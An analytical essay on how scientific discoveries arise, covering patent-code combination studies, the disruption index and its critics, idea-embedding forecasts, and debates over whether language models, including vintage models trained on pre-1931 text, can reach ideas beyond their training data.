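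The field did recover, but probably by doing different work from the dead scientist's, since the newcomers drew on different literature. They seem to have hesitated to challenge an established leader, or to have expected the leader's allies to reject their papers. They resemble the players in Derex and Boyd's experiment who all followed whoever was ahead and never explored the other line. A count of papers can't show what the dead scientists would have discovered, though, so some of those discoveries may still be unmade without anyone having noticed.

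The Nazi government's dismissals caused a larger and more sudden loss. From 1933 it removed Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities, including nearly a fifth of the mathematicians. Göttingen alone lost Emmy Noether, Richard Courant and the physicist Max Born. Waldinger compared departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few. In 2012 he found that the scientists who stayed in the worst-hit departments did not become less productive, even when they had lost excellent colleagues. But in 2010 he had found that mathematics doctoral students whose departments had lost their best professors were less likely to publish their theses in leading journals or to become professors themselves.

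In 2016 Waldinger compared the dismissals of scientists in Nazi Germany with Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Bombed departments recovered within a few years. Decades later, departments that had lost leading scientists were still producing less research, partly because they found it hard to attract good successors. These studies measure a department's output, so they provide little evidence about any particular discovery, and an expelled scientist could still make discoveries abroad.

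In 2014 Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared patenting by American inventors in the research fields of Jewish chemists who had fled to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the refugees' fields. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields, and established inventors did not become more productive. American chemists had been able to read the German journals for years, but many took up the work only after the people who knew it best had arrived in the United States.

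## Whether breakthroughs in papers and patents are combinations

The US Patent Office sorts inventions into categories, which allowed Moser, Voena and Waldinger to count American patents in the refugee chemists' fields. Other researchers have used these categories to test whether inventors combine existing parts. This is a fairer test than collecting examples because the Patent Office has already decided what the parts are.

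In *The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012), by contrast, the philosopher Paul Thagard chose the parts himself. He examined 100 important scientific discoveries and 100 inventions and concluded that all of them were combinations. His parts were mental representations, which include words, images, sounds and feelings. The theory that sound travels in waves, for example, joins the sounds people hear to the waves they see on water. By this standard even oxygen is a combination, because "a gas in which candles burn brightly" joins several familiar ideas. Thagard's 200 cases are weak evidence that the materials for each discovery or invention already existed, though they may reveal something about how people think.

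### Patent codes

For most of its history the US Patent Office labelled each patent with one or more codes for the technologies that made the invention new. There were about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Code 505/160, for instance, covered the use of certain superconductors for measuring and testing.

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, analysed the codes on American patents from 1790 to 2010. They found that 77% had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by 2010. New codes accumulated as quickly as patents until about 1870 and then slowed sharply, but new combinations of codes did not slow. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had.

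Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, divided patents into four kinds, based on whether their technology codes were new, old or mixed, and whether anyone had combined the old ones before. In an earlier working paper on the same question, Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky concluded that original technologies had played "a very limited role" in American invention. Patent examiners also report that groundbreaking discoveries of unknown technologies are rather rare, according to *Combinational inventions*, an article from the European Patent Office.

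The Patent Office's procedures probably make new technologies look rarer than they were. When it created a code, it also added the code to every earlier patent that fitted, so a technology that nobody recognised as separate until 1980 could seem to date from 1880. Inventors also cannot patent a law of nature, and Röntgen did not patent X-rays, so patent records include later X-ray equipment but not the discovery that made it useful.

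The balance between new and old combinations is also less certain than the 60% figure suggests. Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky found that reuse had risen steadily and recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents, whereas Youn and colleagues, who included Lobo and Strumsky, found no change in two centuries. Both papers used the same patent office's codes, so the difference presumably comes from how they sorted the patents. Billington, in *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy*, compared several ways of classifying historical patents and found that the results of statistical studies depend on which one a researcher chooses.

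According to both papers, inventors mostly work with existing technologies and try very few of the possible combinations. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs. The office had granted roughly eight million patents by 2010, so even if every new combination had been a pair, inventors would have tried only about one pair in 2,700. Youn and colleagues estimate that if inventors searched at random among 10,000 codes, the chance of choosing the same combination twice would be about one in 10,000, yet 40% of patents repeat an earlier set. This fits the earlier suggestion that shared problems direct inventors to the same combinations, but it does not show that the inventions are multiples, because a later inventor can read the earlier patent.

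The number of combinations people try also depends on how they work together. *Inventing modern invention* (2024), a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab, describes an "explosion of novelty" in American patents in the first half of the twentieth century and attributes it to industrial research laboratories. Inventors had often collaborated with relatives, but the laboratories let firms assemble teams of specialists. Usher would probably have said that this made all the parts of a solution more likely to come into view at once.

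### Whether unusual combinations do better

Many psychologists and inventors have thought that the best ideas join things that seem far apart. Chan and Schunn (2015) cite several of them, including Sarnoff Mednick, who proposed in 1962 that a combination is more creative the more remote its elements are from each other. If they are right, patents and papers with unusual combinations should be more successful than others.

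Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, used later citations to measure how useful American patents had been. Patents with unfamiliar parts or unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they could produce both failures and breakthroughs. For example, suppose that familiar combinations receive 10 citations on average with a standard deviation of 3, and unfamiliar ones receive 8 with a standard deviation of 6. If both follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the unfamiliar ones will receive more than 20 citations, compared with 0.04% of the familiar ones. Familiar parts are therefore better for making a reliable improvement, but an inventor who wants a breakthrough has a better chance with unfamiliar ones, despite their lower average.

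Unfamiliar parts need not come from distant fields. Youn and colleagues called a combination narrow if all its codes came from one class. The patent on recombinant DNA, which founded an industry, had 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class. In *The double-edged sword of recombination*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) studied nanotechnology patents with a program that groups words that often occur together into topics. Patents that started a new topic were more likely to come from inventors who had searched close to their own field. Broader combinations were associated with economic value.

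The best-known study of scientific papers, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013), covers 17.9 million papers. It treats the journals a paper cites as the parts the paper combines. For every pair of journals, Uzzi and colleagues counted how often papers cited both, and compared this with the count expected if citations were shuffled at random while each paper kept the same number of citations. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts, is the pair's *z*-score. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* and the general journal *Experientia* scored 21.55, so papers cited them together far more often than chance predicts. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

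Each paper has many such pairs. Uzzi and colleagues used the median score to measure how conventional most of a paper's references were, and the tenth percentile to measure how unusual its most unusual references were. They then checked which papers became hits, meaning the 5% with the most citations after eight years.

| Bulk of the references | Contains unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
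| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

Papers that added a few unusual pairs to otherwise very conventional references were the most likely to become hits, at nearly twice the average rate. But they made up only 6.7% of papers, so they account for about an eighth of the hits. Unusual pairs were more common in papers by three or more authors (49.7%) than in papers by one (36.1%), which fits the idea that teams combine parts no single member has.

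This is good evidence that a little distance between the combined ideas is associated with popularity, but a pair of journals is a crude substitute for a pair of ideas. Two papers in the same journal may have nothing in common. Authors also disguise how they reached their results. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his theory of gravitation in traditional geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing it, so an analysis of his references would have missed the calculus.

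### The disruption index

In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li and colleagues tested their view that breakthroughs replace dominant ideas and seldom come from joining distant ones.

They measured replacement with the *disruption index*, which they also used to search for multiples. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had proposed it for patents in 2017. For any paper, let *N*ₐ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*ᵦ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *N*꜀ the number that cite only its references. The index is

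$$D = \frac{N_a - N_b}{N_a + N_b + N_c}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the older work. Then *D* is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. That is a very high score, since about 95% of papers score below 0.02. If 2,000 later papers had cited only the older work, *D* would have been about 0.01. A paper therefore scores low if the work it cites stays popular, even when most of the people who cite the paper ignore that work.

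Li and colleagues compared this index with the journal-pair measure for 41 million papers. The more unusual a paper's references were, the lower its disruption score tended to be. This held in the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, in every period since 1965, and for teams of every size. Among 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations each, those with unusual references tended to be about a different topic from their most-cited reference. Among papers with a positive index, the most disruptive were closest in topic to their most-cited reference. Li and colleagues conclude that distant combinations carry a dominant idea into new subjects, and that disruptive work overturns the idea where it already dominates.

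Li and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year has stayed about the same for six decades, while the number with highly unusual references has grown rapidly. In Weitzman's model, growth depends on how many combinations researchers have the resources to test. Li and colleagues think testing more combinations would not help much if scientists keep extending established ideas.

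Some scientists may prefer bold work and cite little, while others read widely. To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues compared two versions of each of 2,461 papers, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the references became more unusual in the second version, its disruption score fell.

Authors usually add references when they revise, which is a problem for this test. One of the examples went from 11 references to 47. If a later author who cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing any particular one of its references, 80% of those authors will cite none of them when there are 11, and only 39% when there are 47. Leaving *N*꜀ aside, the index falls from 0.60 to −0.23, although the idea in the paper has not changed. A longer list is also more likely to include a distant journal. So the number of references alone could make unusual papers look less disruptive.

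Li and colleagues got the same result with a second measure of novelty, the greatest distance between any two fields in a paper's references. But this distance can only stay the same or grow as an author adds references, so it has the same weakness. Their comparisons by field, period, team size and number of citations do not remove it, because none of them holds the length of the reference list constant. The data do show a negative link, but it may partly reflect the length of reference lists.

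### Whether the index measures innovation

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, raise a more basic objection. They are responding to an article in *Science*, co-written by Lingfei Wu, who also co-wrote *Innovation by Displacement*. The article used the index to argue that scientists become less disruptive as they age. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it without its references and a third cites it with them, though nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough.

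They also recalculated the article's figures for countries. Iraq and Nigeria, which the article had not labelled on its chart, had the largest shares of papers with a positive index, 57.5% and 56%, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small research systems may replace internationally known references with local ones, or that the index reflects citing habits unrelated to a paper's content. Missing data may also contribute, because the database used, OpenAlex, leaves out references to works it does not hold. If it holds none of a paper's references, *N*ᵦ and *N*꜀ are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1.

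This is a convincing case against ranking countries by the index or treating every positive score as a sign of innovation. It is a weaker case against comparing papers with at least 500 citations, since none of those can score highly because of three readers. Li and colleagues also have some evidence that experts agree with the index. In an earlier survey, 20 researchers in five countries named papers that had broken with previous work and papers that had developed it. The first group averaged 0.21 and the second −0.011. A random paper from the first group would score higher than a random paper from the second about 83% of the time.

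However, Kim and colleagues found that much of a high disruption score comes from how many references and citations a paper has. They shuffled the citations in a large database while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. The shuffling destroyed any information about what had replaced what, yet papers that had won Nobel Prizes still had very high disruption scores. When the researchers allowed for the number of citations, the scores did not help to predict which papers had won a prize.

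One citation between co-discoverers can also lower a paper's score, as it did for the physicist Peter Higgs. In 1964 Higgs, and independently François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how particles can have mass. Higgs cited their paper, and his has a score of −0.27. Kim and colleagues calculate that the score would have been 0.28 without that citation.

### Turing's seven references

Li and colleagues' favourite example is Turing's 1936 paper, which has a disruption score of 0.71. Its references score −13.75 on a scale where unusual ones score above zero, so a search for distant combinations would have missed it. Li and colleagues argue that Turing took up a problem other logicians were working on and gave it a new foundation, based on machines instead of systems of symbols.

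The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a definite procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic can be proved. To show that there is none, Turing first had to define a procedure. He imagined a person calculating on squared paper. At any moment this person looks at a few symbols and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. The symbols and the state determine whether the person writes a symbol, moves to another square or changes state. A machine with a long paper tape could do the same.

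Turing then wrote each machine's instructions as a single number, so that one machine could read another's number and imitate it. Finally, he supposed that some machine could tell from these numbers which machines would print digits forever, and derived a contradiction. From this he showed that no machine can do what Hilbert wanted either.

Two of these steps came from other people. Gödel had already turned statements into numbers, and in the nineteenth century Georg Cantor had used the same kind of contradiction to prove that there are more decimals than whole numbers. The analysis of the person with the squared paper was Turing's own. Gödel had not accepted Church's definition of a procedure, but Turing's convinced him. Nobody could have found that analysis by studying Turing's references, because it came from thinking about something every schoolchild does. The paper is therefore partly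 a combination of nearby ideas and partly a new analysis of a familiar activity.

In the same year, the American logician Emil Post independently described almost the same device, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes, marking and erasing them by fixed rules. However, Post did not describe a machine that could imitate all the others.

It is harder to agree that Turing displaced Gödel, whose 1931 paper is the most cited of the seven references in Turing's paper. Gödel's theorems are still true, logicians still teach them, and Turing's paper depends on Gödel's methods. Turing's paper scores high because people who cite it rarely cite Gödel as well, as one would expect if many of them are computer scientists who don't need Gödel's theorems.

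### Near and distant combinations

A discovery can both recombine existing ideas and displace older work, since recombination concerns how the discovery was made and displacement concerns what happened to older work afterwards. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Li and colleagues describe it as displacing a 1997 design that read text one word at a time. But the Transformer's main component, a way of letting each word draw on all the others, had already appeared as an addition to networks of the older kind. The researchers replaced the dominant design by keeping this component, joining it to other standard components from their own field, and removing the part that read one word at a time. Much of the improvement came from that removal.

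Some distant combinations also displace older work. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues at IBM took a method that physicists used to simulate the atoms in a hot material and applied it to problems such as arranging circuits on a chip. They started with large random changes and gradually allowed only smaller ones, as if the circuit were cooling. Their paper has both unusual references and a high disruption score.

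Li and colleagues give both scores for 17 breakthroughs that scientists or the editors of *Nature* chose. Eight of the 17 (47%) have unusual references. Among all papers of the 1980s and 1990s, Uzzi and colleagues found unusual pairs in about 41%. The comparison is rough because the breakthroughs range from 1936 to 2003, but it gives no sign that breakthroughs use distant combinations much more or less often than other papers.

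Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, concluded instead that the greatest inventions tend to be both novel and disruptive. They ranked American patents from 1982 to 2015 by how often later patents cited them, how novel their use of earlier knowledge was, and how far they broke with the past. Then they looked for the formula that best picked out patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The best formula used only a patent's lowest rank, so a patent in the 99th percentile for citations, the 95th for disruption and the 40th for novelty would score 0.40. Exceptions include the patent on copying DNA automatically, which ranks extremely high for citations and disruption but not for novelty.

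The evidence for displacement therefore refutes, at most, the version of recombination that Mednick and others held, in which combinations are better when the ideas are further apart. It doesn't refute Ogburn's version, because these studies count combinations of closely related ideas as conventional, and nobody has shown that disruptive papers lack them. The studies also can't detect a discovery like Röntgen's, which had an unusual result but ordinary references and equipment.

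### Maps of ideas

If people mostly combine ideas that are already close together, it should be possible to predict which ideas they will combine next. Researchers have tried this with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words or papers so that those used in similar contexts have similar lists. Each list is like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions.

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues mapped the words in 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. They looked for materials that lay close to the word "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) but that nobody had studied for this purpose. To test the method, they used only abstracts from before a chosen year, then checked which materials were studied later. The materials closest to the word were on average eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics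 within five years.

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans improved such predictions in 2023 by linking each paper to its authors as well as to the materials it mentioned. A material counted as close to a property if one scientist had worked on both, or if a scientist who had worked on one had a co-author who had worked on the other. The predictions were up to four times as precise as those based on the content of papers alone. This result supports Merton's belief that a discovery depends on who is in a position to make it, and it suggests a way to measure this before the discovery happens.

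Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe a culture as a space of this kind and each person's thinking as a path through it. They write that the measured geometry of this space can predict which papers will be influential and which will appear as "twins", almost simultaneous discoveries by people in overlapping parts of the space. They see this as evidence that culture limits what people can imagine.

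The claim about twins goes further than the evidence cited for it. Kim and colleagues found twins by comparing the later work that drew on each paper, so they could recognise a multiple only after other scientists had used both papers. This is a good way to find multiples but not to forecast them. The thermoelectric study did make forecasts, but only of which known materials people would test for a known property, and people can test a material that turns out to work poorly. A map made from earlier papers also could not have included X-rays before Röntgen discovered them by seeing a screen glow.

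Guilbeault and colleagues also expect such forecasts to become less reliable as the programs that draw the maps begin to influence what people write and study. If scientists use a program to decide where to look next, it helps create the pattern it was supposed to predict. Sourati and Evans used the map in the opposite way, changing their program to avoid areas where experts were already working and to suggest materials that seemed promising but that no scientist was well placed to think of.

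## Whether a language model can reach ideas beyond its training text

Sourati and Evans's program could suggest a material that no scientist was well placed to think of, but it had to choose from materials already in the literature. A language model has no such list. It writes one fragment at a time, so most of its longer sentences are new. That novelty is trivial, since most weather reports also contain new sentences. The harder question is whether a model can reach an idea that is true, that nobody has thought of before, and that does not follow by routine steps from what people have written.

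### Models as cultural technologies

In the 2025 *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (who also made the materials maps) argued that people misunderstand large models when they think of them as intelligent agents. They put models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. On this view, a model is a little like a library, so we wouldn't expect it to have new ideas.

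Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, had applied this to invention two years earlier, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They argued that finding out what is true, unlike passing on what people know, takes an agent that acts on the world and learns from what happens. In one experiment, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A teapot works because it has a round base to trace, although a ruler is more closely associated with compasses. Most of the children picked the teapot, and the models generally did worse. Those scores are too old to show much about current models, but the theory still predicts that a model will fail where the usual associations between words point away from the answer.

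Farrell and his co-authors' comparison of language models to technologies such as markets has two weaknesses. First, a market price can reflect what thousands of traders know and still be a number that none of them knew, so a technology that only pools knowledge can produce something new. Second, developers reward models for proofs that a computer has checked, so a model can learn from something other than a record of what people have said. The comparison is stronger where no such check exists. For example, a computer can't check a theory of gravity without observations.

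### Why a model might be unable to jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, makes a narrower argument about physics in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Einstein thought that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, so the scientist has to jump to them, and can then deduce their consequences and compare these with experience.

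Zahavy describes the jump using the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. If you know that a bag holds only white beans, you can deduce that a handful from it will be white. If you draw many white handfuls from an unknown bag, you can conclude by induction that all its beans are white. If you find white beans on a table beside the first bag, you can guess by abduction that they came from it. That guess would explain the beans on the table, but it may be wrong.

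According to Zahavy, models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but neither would have produced general relativity.

Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and there was hardly any. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, or 538 million seconds of arc, and over that time Newton's theory got the direction of its orbit wrong by only 43 seconds of arc. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Astronomers also had a simpler explanation for the discrepancy, a hypothetical planet they called Vulcan.

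Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly deduce general relativity if given Einstein's premises, and could have found the mistake that cost Einstein two years. It might also notice that Newton's gravity conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism. But someone would have to supply the equivalence principle, which Einstein reached by imagining that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. Zahavy calls this kind of reasoning manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for thinking by doing, and concludes that a model with only words can't do it. He suggests connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act, so that a model could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a format for adding visual thought experiments to a model's written reasoning. It gives a design and training objectives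 for such a model and calls for the data to train it.

The argument treats the way Einstein found the equivalence principle as the way anyone would have to find it. Einstein had not fallen off a roof either, and anyone who knows that all bodies fall equally fast can work out in words that a falling man's hat will float beside him. Einstein's bold step was to extend this from falling bodies to every kind of experiment, including those with light, and it is not clear that this step depends on a sensation.

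"Abduction" also covers easier things than inventing an axiom, such as reading an error message and guessing the cause. Zahavy accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about finding a hidden rule from a few examples, tests the ability to explain sparse observations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of those puzzles in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the supposed limit debated, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system generated. It describes these predictions as "selected", however, and a few confirmed guesses are weaker evidence if there were many others. This leaves Zahavy's narrower claim that models can't invent the premises of a new physical theory.

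### Planck, and some replies

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that models can't make the jump but disagree about why. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 was trying to explain how much radiation a hot body gives off at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the total was infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size

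$$E = h\nu$$

where ν is the frequency and *h* is a constant. At high frequencies one unit is more energy than a warm body can usually spare, so the total stays finite. Planck needed no bodily experience to think of this.

Balani and Panda think he needed an error he could not ignore. The numbers inside a language model stay fixed while it answers, so nothing forces it to give up a bad rule. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks got harder, while the spread of its probabilities over possible answers hardly changed, so it was about as confident on the hard tasks as on the easy ones.

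The history does not fit their account very well. They write that Planck had no dataset to compress, but in October 1900 he found his formula by fitting it to new measurements of infrared radiation, and he worked out the energy units over the following weeks to explain why it fitted. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, list that formula among the equations that matched data without explaining it. The idea that an error must have physical consequences is also hard to apply to Planck, because a wrong formula would not have harmed his body. A model that runs a program, reads that it failed and tries another approach is responding to an error even though its weights have not changed. The observation about confidence is more useful, because a system that can't recognize when its answers are unreliable will not recognize when it needs a new idea.

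Balani and Panda also describe two earlier replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman took the particle physicists' largely deductive route to Einstein's equations. That route starts from quantum field theory, which did not exist when Einstein found them, so it shows only that someone born later could avoid the jump. Farmer suggests that the equivalence principle may be an "identity abduction", the recognition that two separately developed structures are the same. Physics textbooks had long used one number for how strongly gravity pulls on a body and another for how hard the body is to accelerate, and the two always agreed. If Farmer is right, the jump looks much like recombination, and a system trained on all the textbooks might be well placed to make it.

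The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors are sceptical for another reason. Training text is full of explanations that people have already worked out, so a model can produce what looks like an inference to the best explanation without having made one. This objection concerns the evidence, and an experimenter can respond by controlling what the model has read or can recognise.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of the second kind. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two accounts of the same findings was the real reinterpretation, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies rather than Hendrik Lorentz's, which kept the ether. It saw each case with the real names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

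| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Statistics removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that the model behaves as though it is recalling rather than judging. The invented cases fit this less well, because the model can't have read about them and still did well when it saw the names. Names carry meaning, so removing them may make a problem harder as well as less familiar. The model's perfect score on the Einstein case, even when it was disguised, may mean that it recognised the equations. Changing the names is therefore an unreliable way to hide a famous discovery from a modern model.

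### Knowledge up to 1911

The other approach is to train a model that has never read about the discovery. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in early 2026 as a test for artificial general intelligence. Developers would give a system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be hard to attribute to recall if the training text really stopped there. Historians have found nobody else who was working towards the theory independently of Einstein.

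Einstein published the equivalence principle at the end of 1907, so a model trained on everything written before 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy says it could never reach. It would also have special relativity and Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional geometry of 1908. It would still have to connect gravity with curvature and find the field equations, which Zahavy thinks a model might manage. Testing whether a model could reach the equivalence principle itself would require a training cutoff before December 1907.

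A failure would also be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test despite being capable of new ideas.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers have begun to build such *vintage models*, a phrase they take from the AI researcher Owain Evans. These are some of the ones available by the middle of 2026:

| Model | Text up to | Adjustable numbers |
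|---|---|---|
| Cristi Constantin's home-made model | 1900 | 0.34 billion |
| Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* | 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |

*Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026), a programmer's account of a hobby project, puts the project's total cost at about $80. Hla's project most resembled Hassabis's proposal. He trained a model on text from before 1900, described the results of landmark experiments to it, and asked what they meant. He reported that the model was too small to reason properly but that its answers sometimes showed glimpses of the right ideas, such as that light comes in definite amounts of energy or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

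Those answers are striking, but Hla knew which experiments had turned out to matter. A physicist in 1900 had thousands of results to consider and no one to point out the important ones. Anyone who samples many answers from a small model and knows what to look for will tend to notice the good ones. Without a count of the wrong answers, we can't tell how much better the model did than guessing.

The largest of the four is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of mostly English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). General relativity is in its training text, so they propose testing it on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's paper of 1936. They began with a simpler measurement, calculating how probable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model.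 Events after 1930 were less probable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the decline levelled off.

Researchers also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language that did not exist in 1930. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This required connecting the idea of undoing something with a notation absent from its training text, which is a real but very small generalisation.

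Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter version. That version, trained on old books, scored between 20% and 23% on the benchmark's knowledge questions, while two large models trained on the modern web, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, scored 98% and 94%.

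### Small models, bad scans and leaks

The main reason not to read much into these models' failures is that the models are small. Levine and colleagues built a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on web text. Talkie did worse on standard tests, although removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. If the twin, which has probably read many explanations of general relativity, can't complete a derivation, then a vintage model's failure to discover the theory is not evidence about the limits of its training text.

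Yet a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than four thousand years to read 260 billion tokens. Einstein read a tiny fraction of that and learned far more from it. A vintage model's failures may therefore reflect inefficient learning, which a larger model or a better method could improve.

Poor scans make this worse. Everything from before 1931 was printed on paper, and the programs that turn page images into text make many mistakes with old type. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern scanning programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Scanning mistakes probably do more damage to equations than to prose, because a single misread symbol can ruin an equation.

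Language is also a problem, because a model trained mostly on English books would be missing much of the work available to Einstein and Grossmann. Einstein wrote in German, and most of the mathematics he needed for curved space had been published in German, French and Italian.

Leaked text can cause the opposite error by making a model look inventive. An old book may carry a modern introduction or footnote, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency still leaked into an earlier version of talkie, and facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into the larger one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, describes a check in which the model answers a question about each of 2,344 events from 1700 to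 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak. The check can't rule out every leak, because a correct answer about an event of 1850 could come from a modern footnote. One leaked sentence about curved space would matter much more than a leak about an election.

Later training can also leak knowledge into a model. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers while teaching it to hold a conversation, and this training left an earlier version talking in lists, like a modern website. A grader trained on modern physics could steer a model towards relativity without ever mentioning it, by rewarding answers consistent with that physics.

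One of these models may fail because of its size, or succeed because the idea leaked into its training text. Neither result would yet be much evidence on whether training text limits the ideas a model can reach.

### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, approach the limit mathematically. They start from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's. It uses the number of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has not seen is about 20%.

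In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this to explain why language models state falsehoods. Take a fact that follows no rule, such as the year a novel came out. If a large share of such facts appear only once in the training text, there must be many that never appear. A model with accurate probabilities will put some probability on statements it has not seen, and nearly all of those are false. But Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery.

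Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption. They suppose that among the unseen statements there is a small *frontier* of plausible ones, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The model discovers something when it produces a frontier statement that is true. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected share of discoveries} \;\le\; \beta\left(\hat{\mu} + \mathrm{CE} + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

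Here μ̂ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents *N*. CE, the calibration error, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. The square root accounts for chance variation in which documents were collected.

Suppose there are 10,000 documents, 30% of the facts in them appear only once, the calibration error is 0.05, and no frontier statement has a probability of being true above β = 50%. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.035, so true frontier statements can make up at most 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.035), or about 19%, of what the model produces. If only 10% of the facts appear once, the limit falls to about 9%. The model must also produce, on average, at least one false frontier statement for every true one when β is 50%, and at least nine when β is 10%.

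This is an upper limit, and a model may do much worse. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows α or β for a real science, so the formula can't predict how many discoveries a model will make. It does predict that a model should be able to make more discoveries when there are more facts seen once, and they tested this in two fields.

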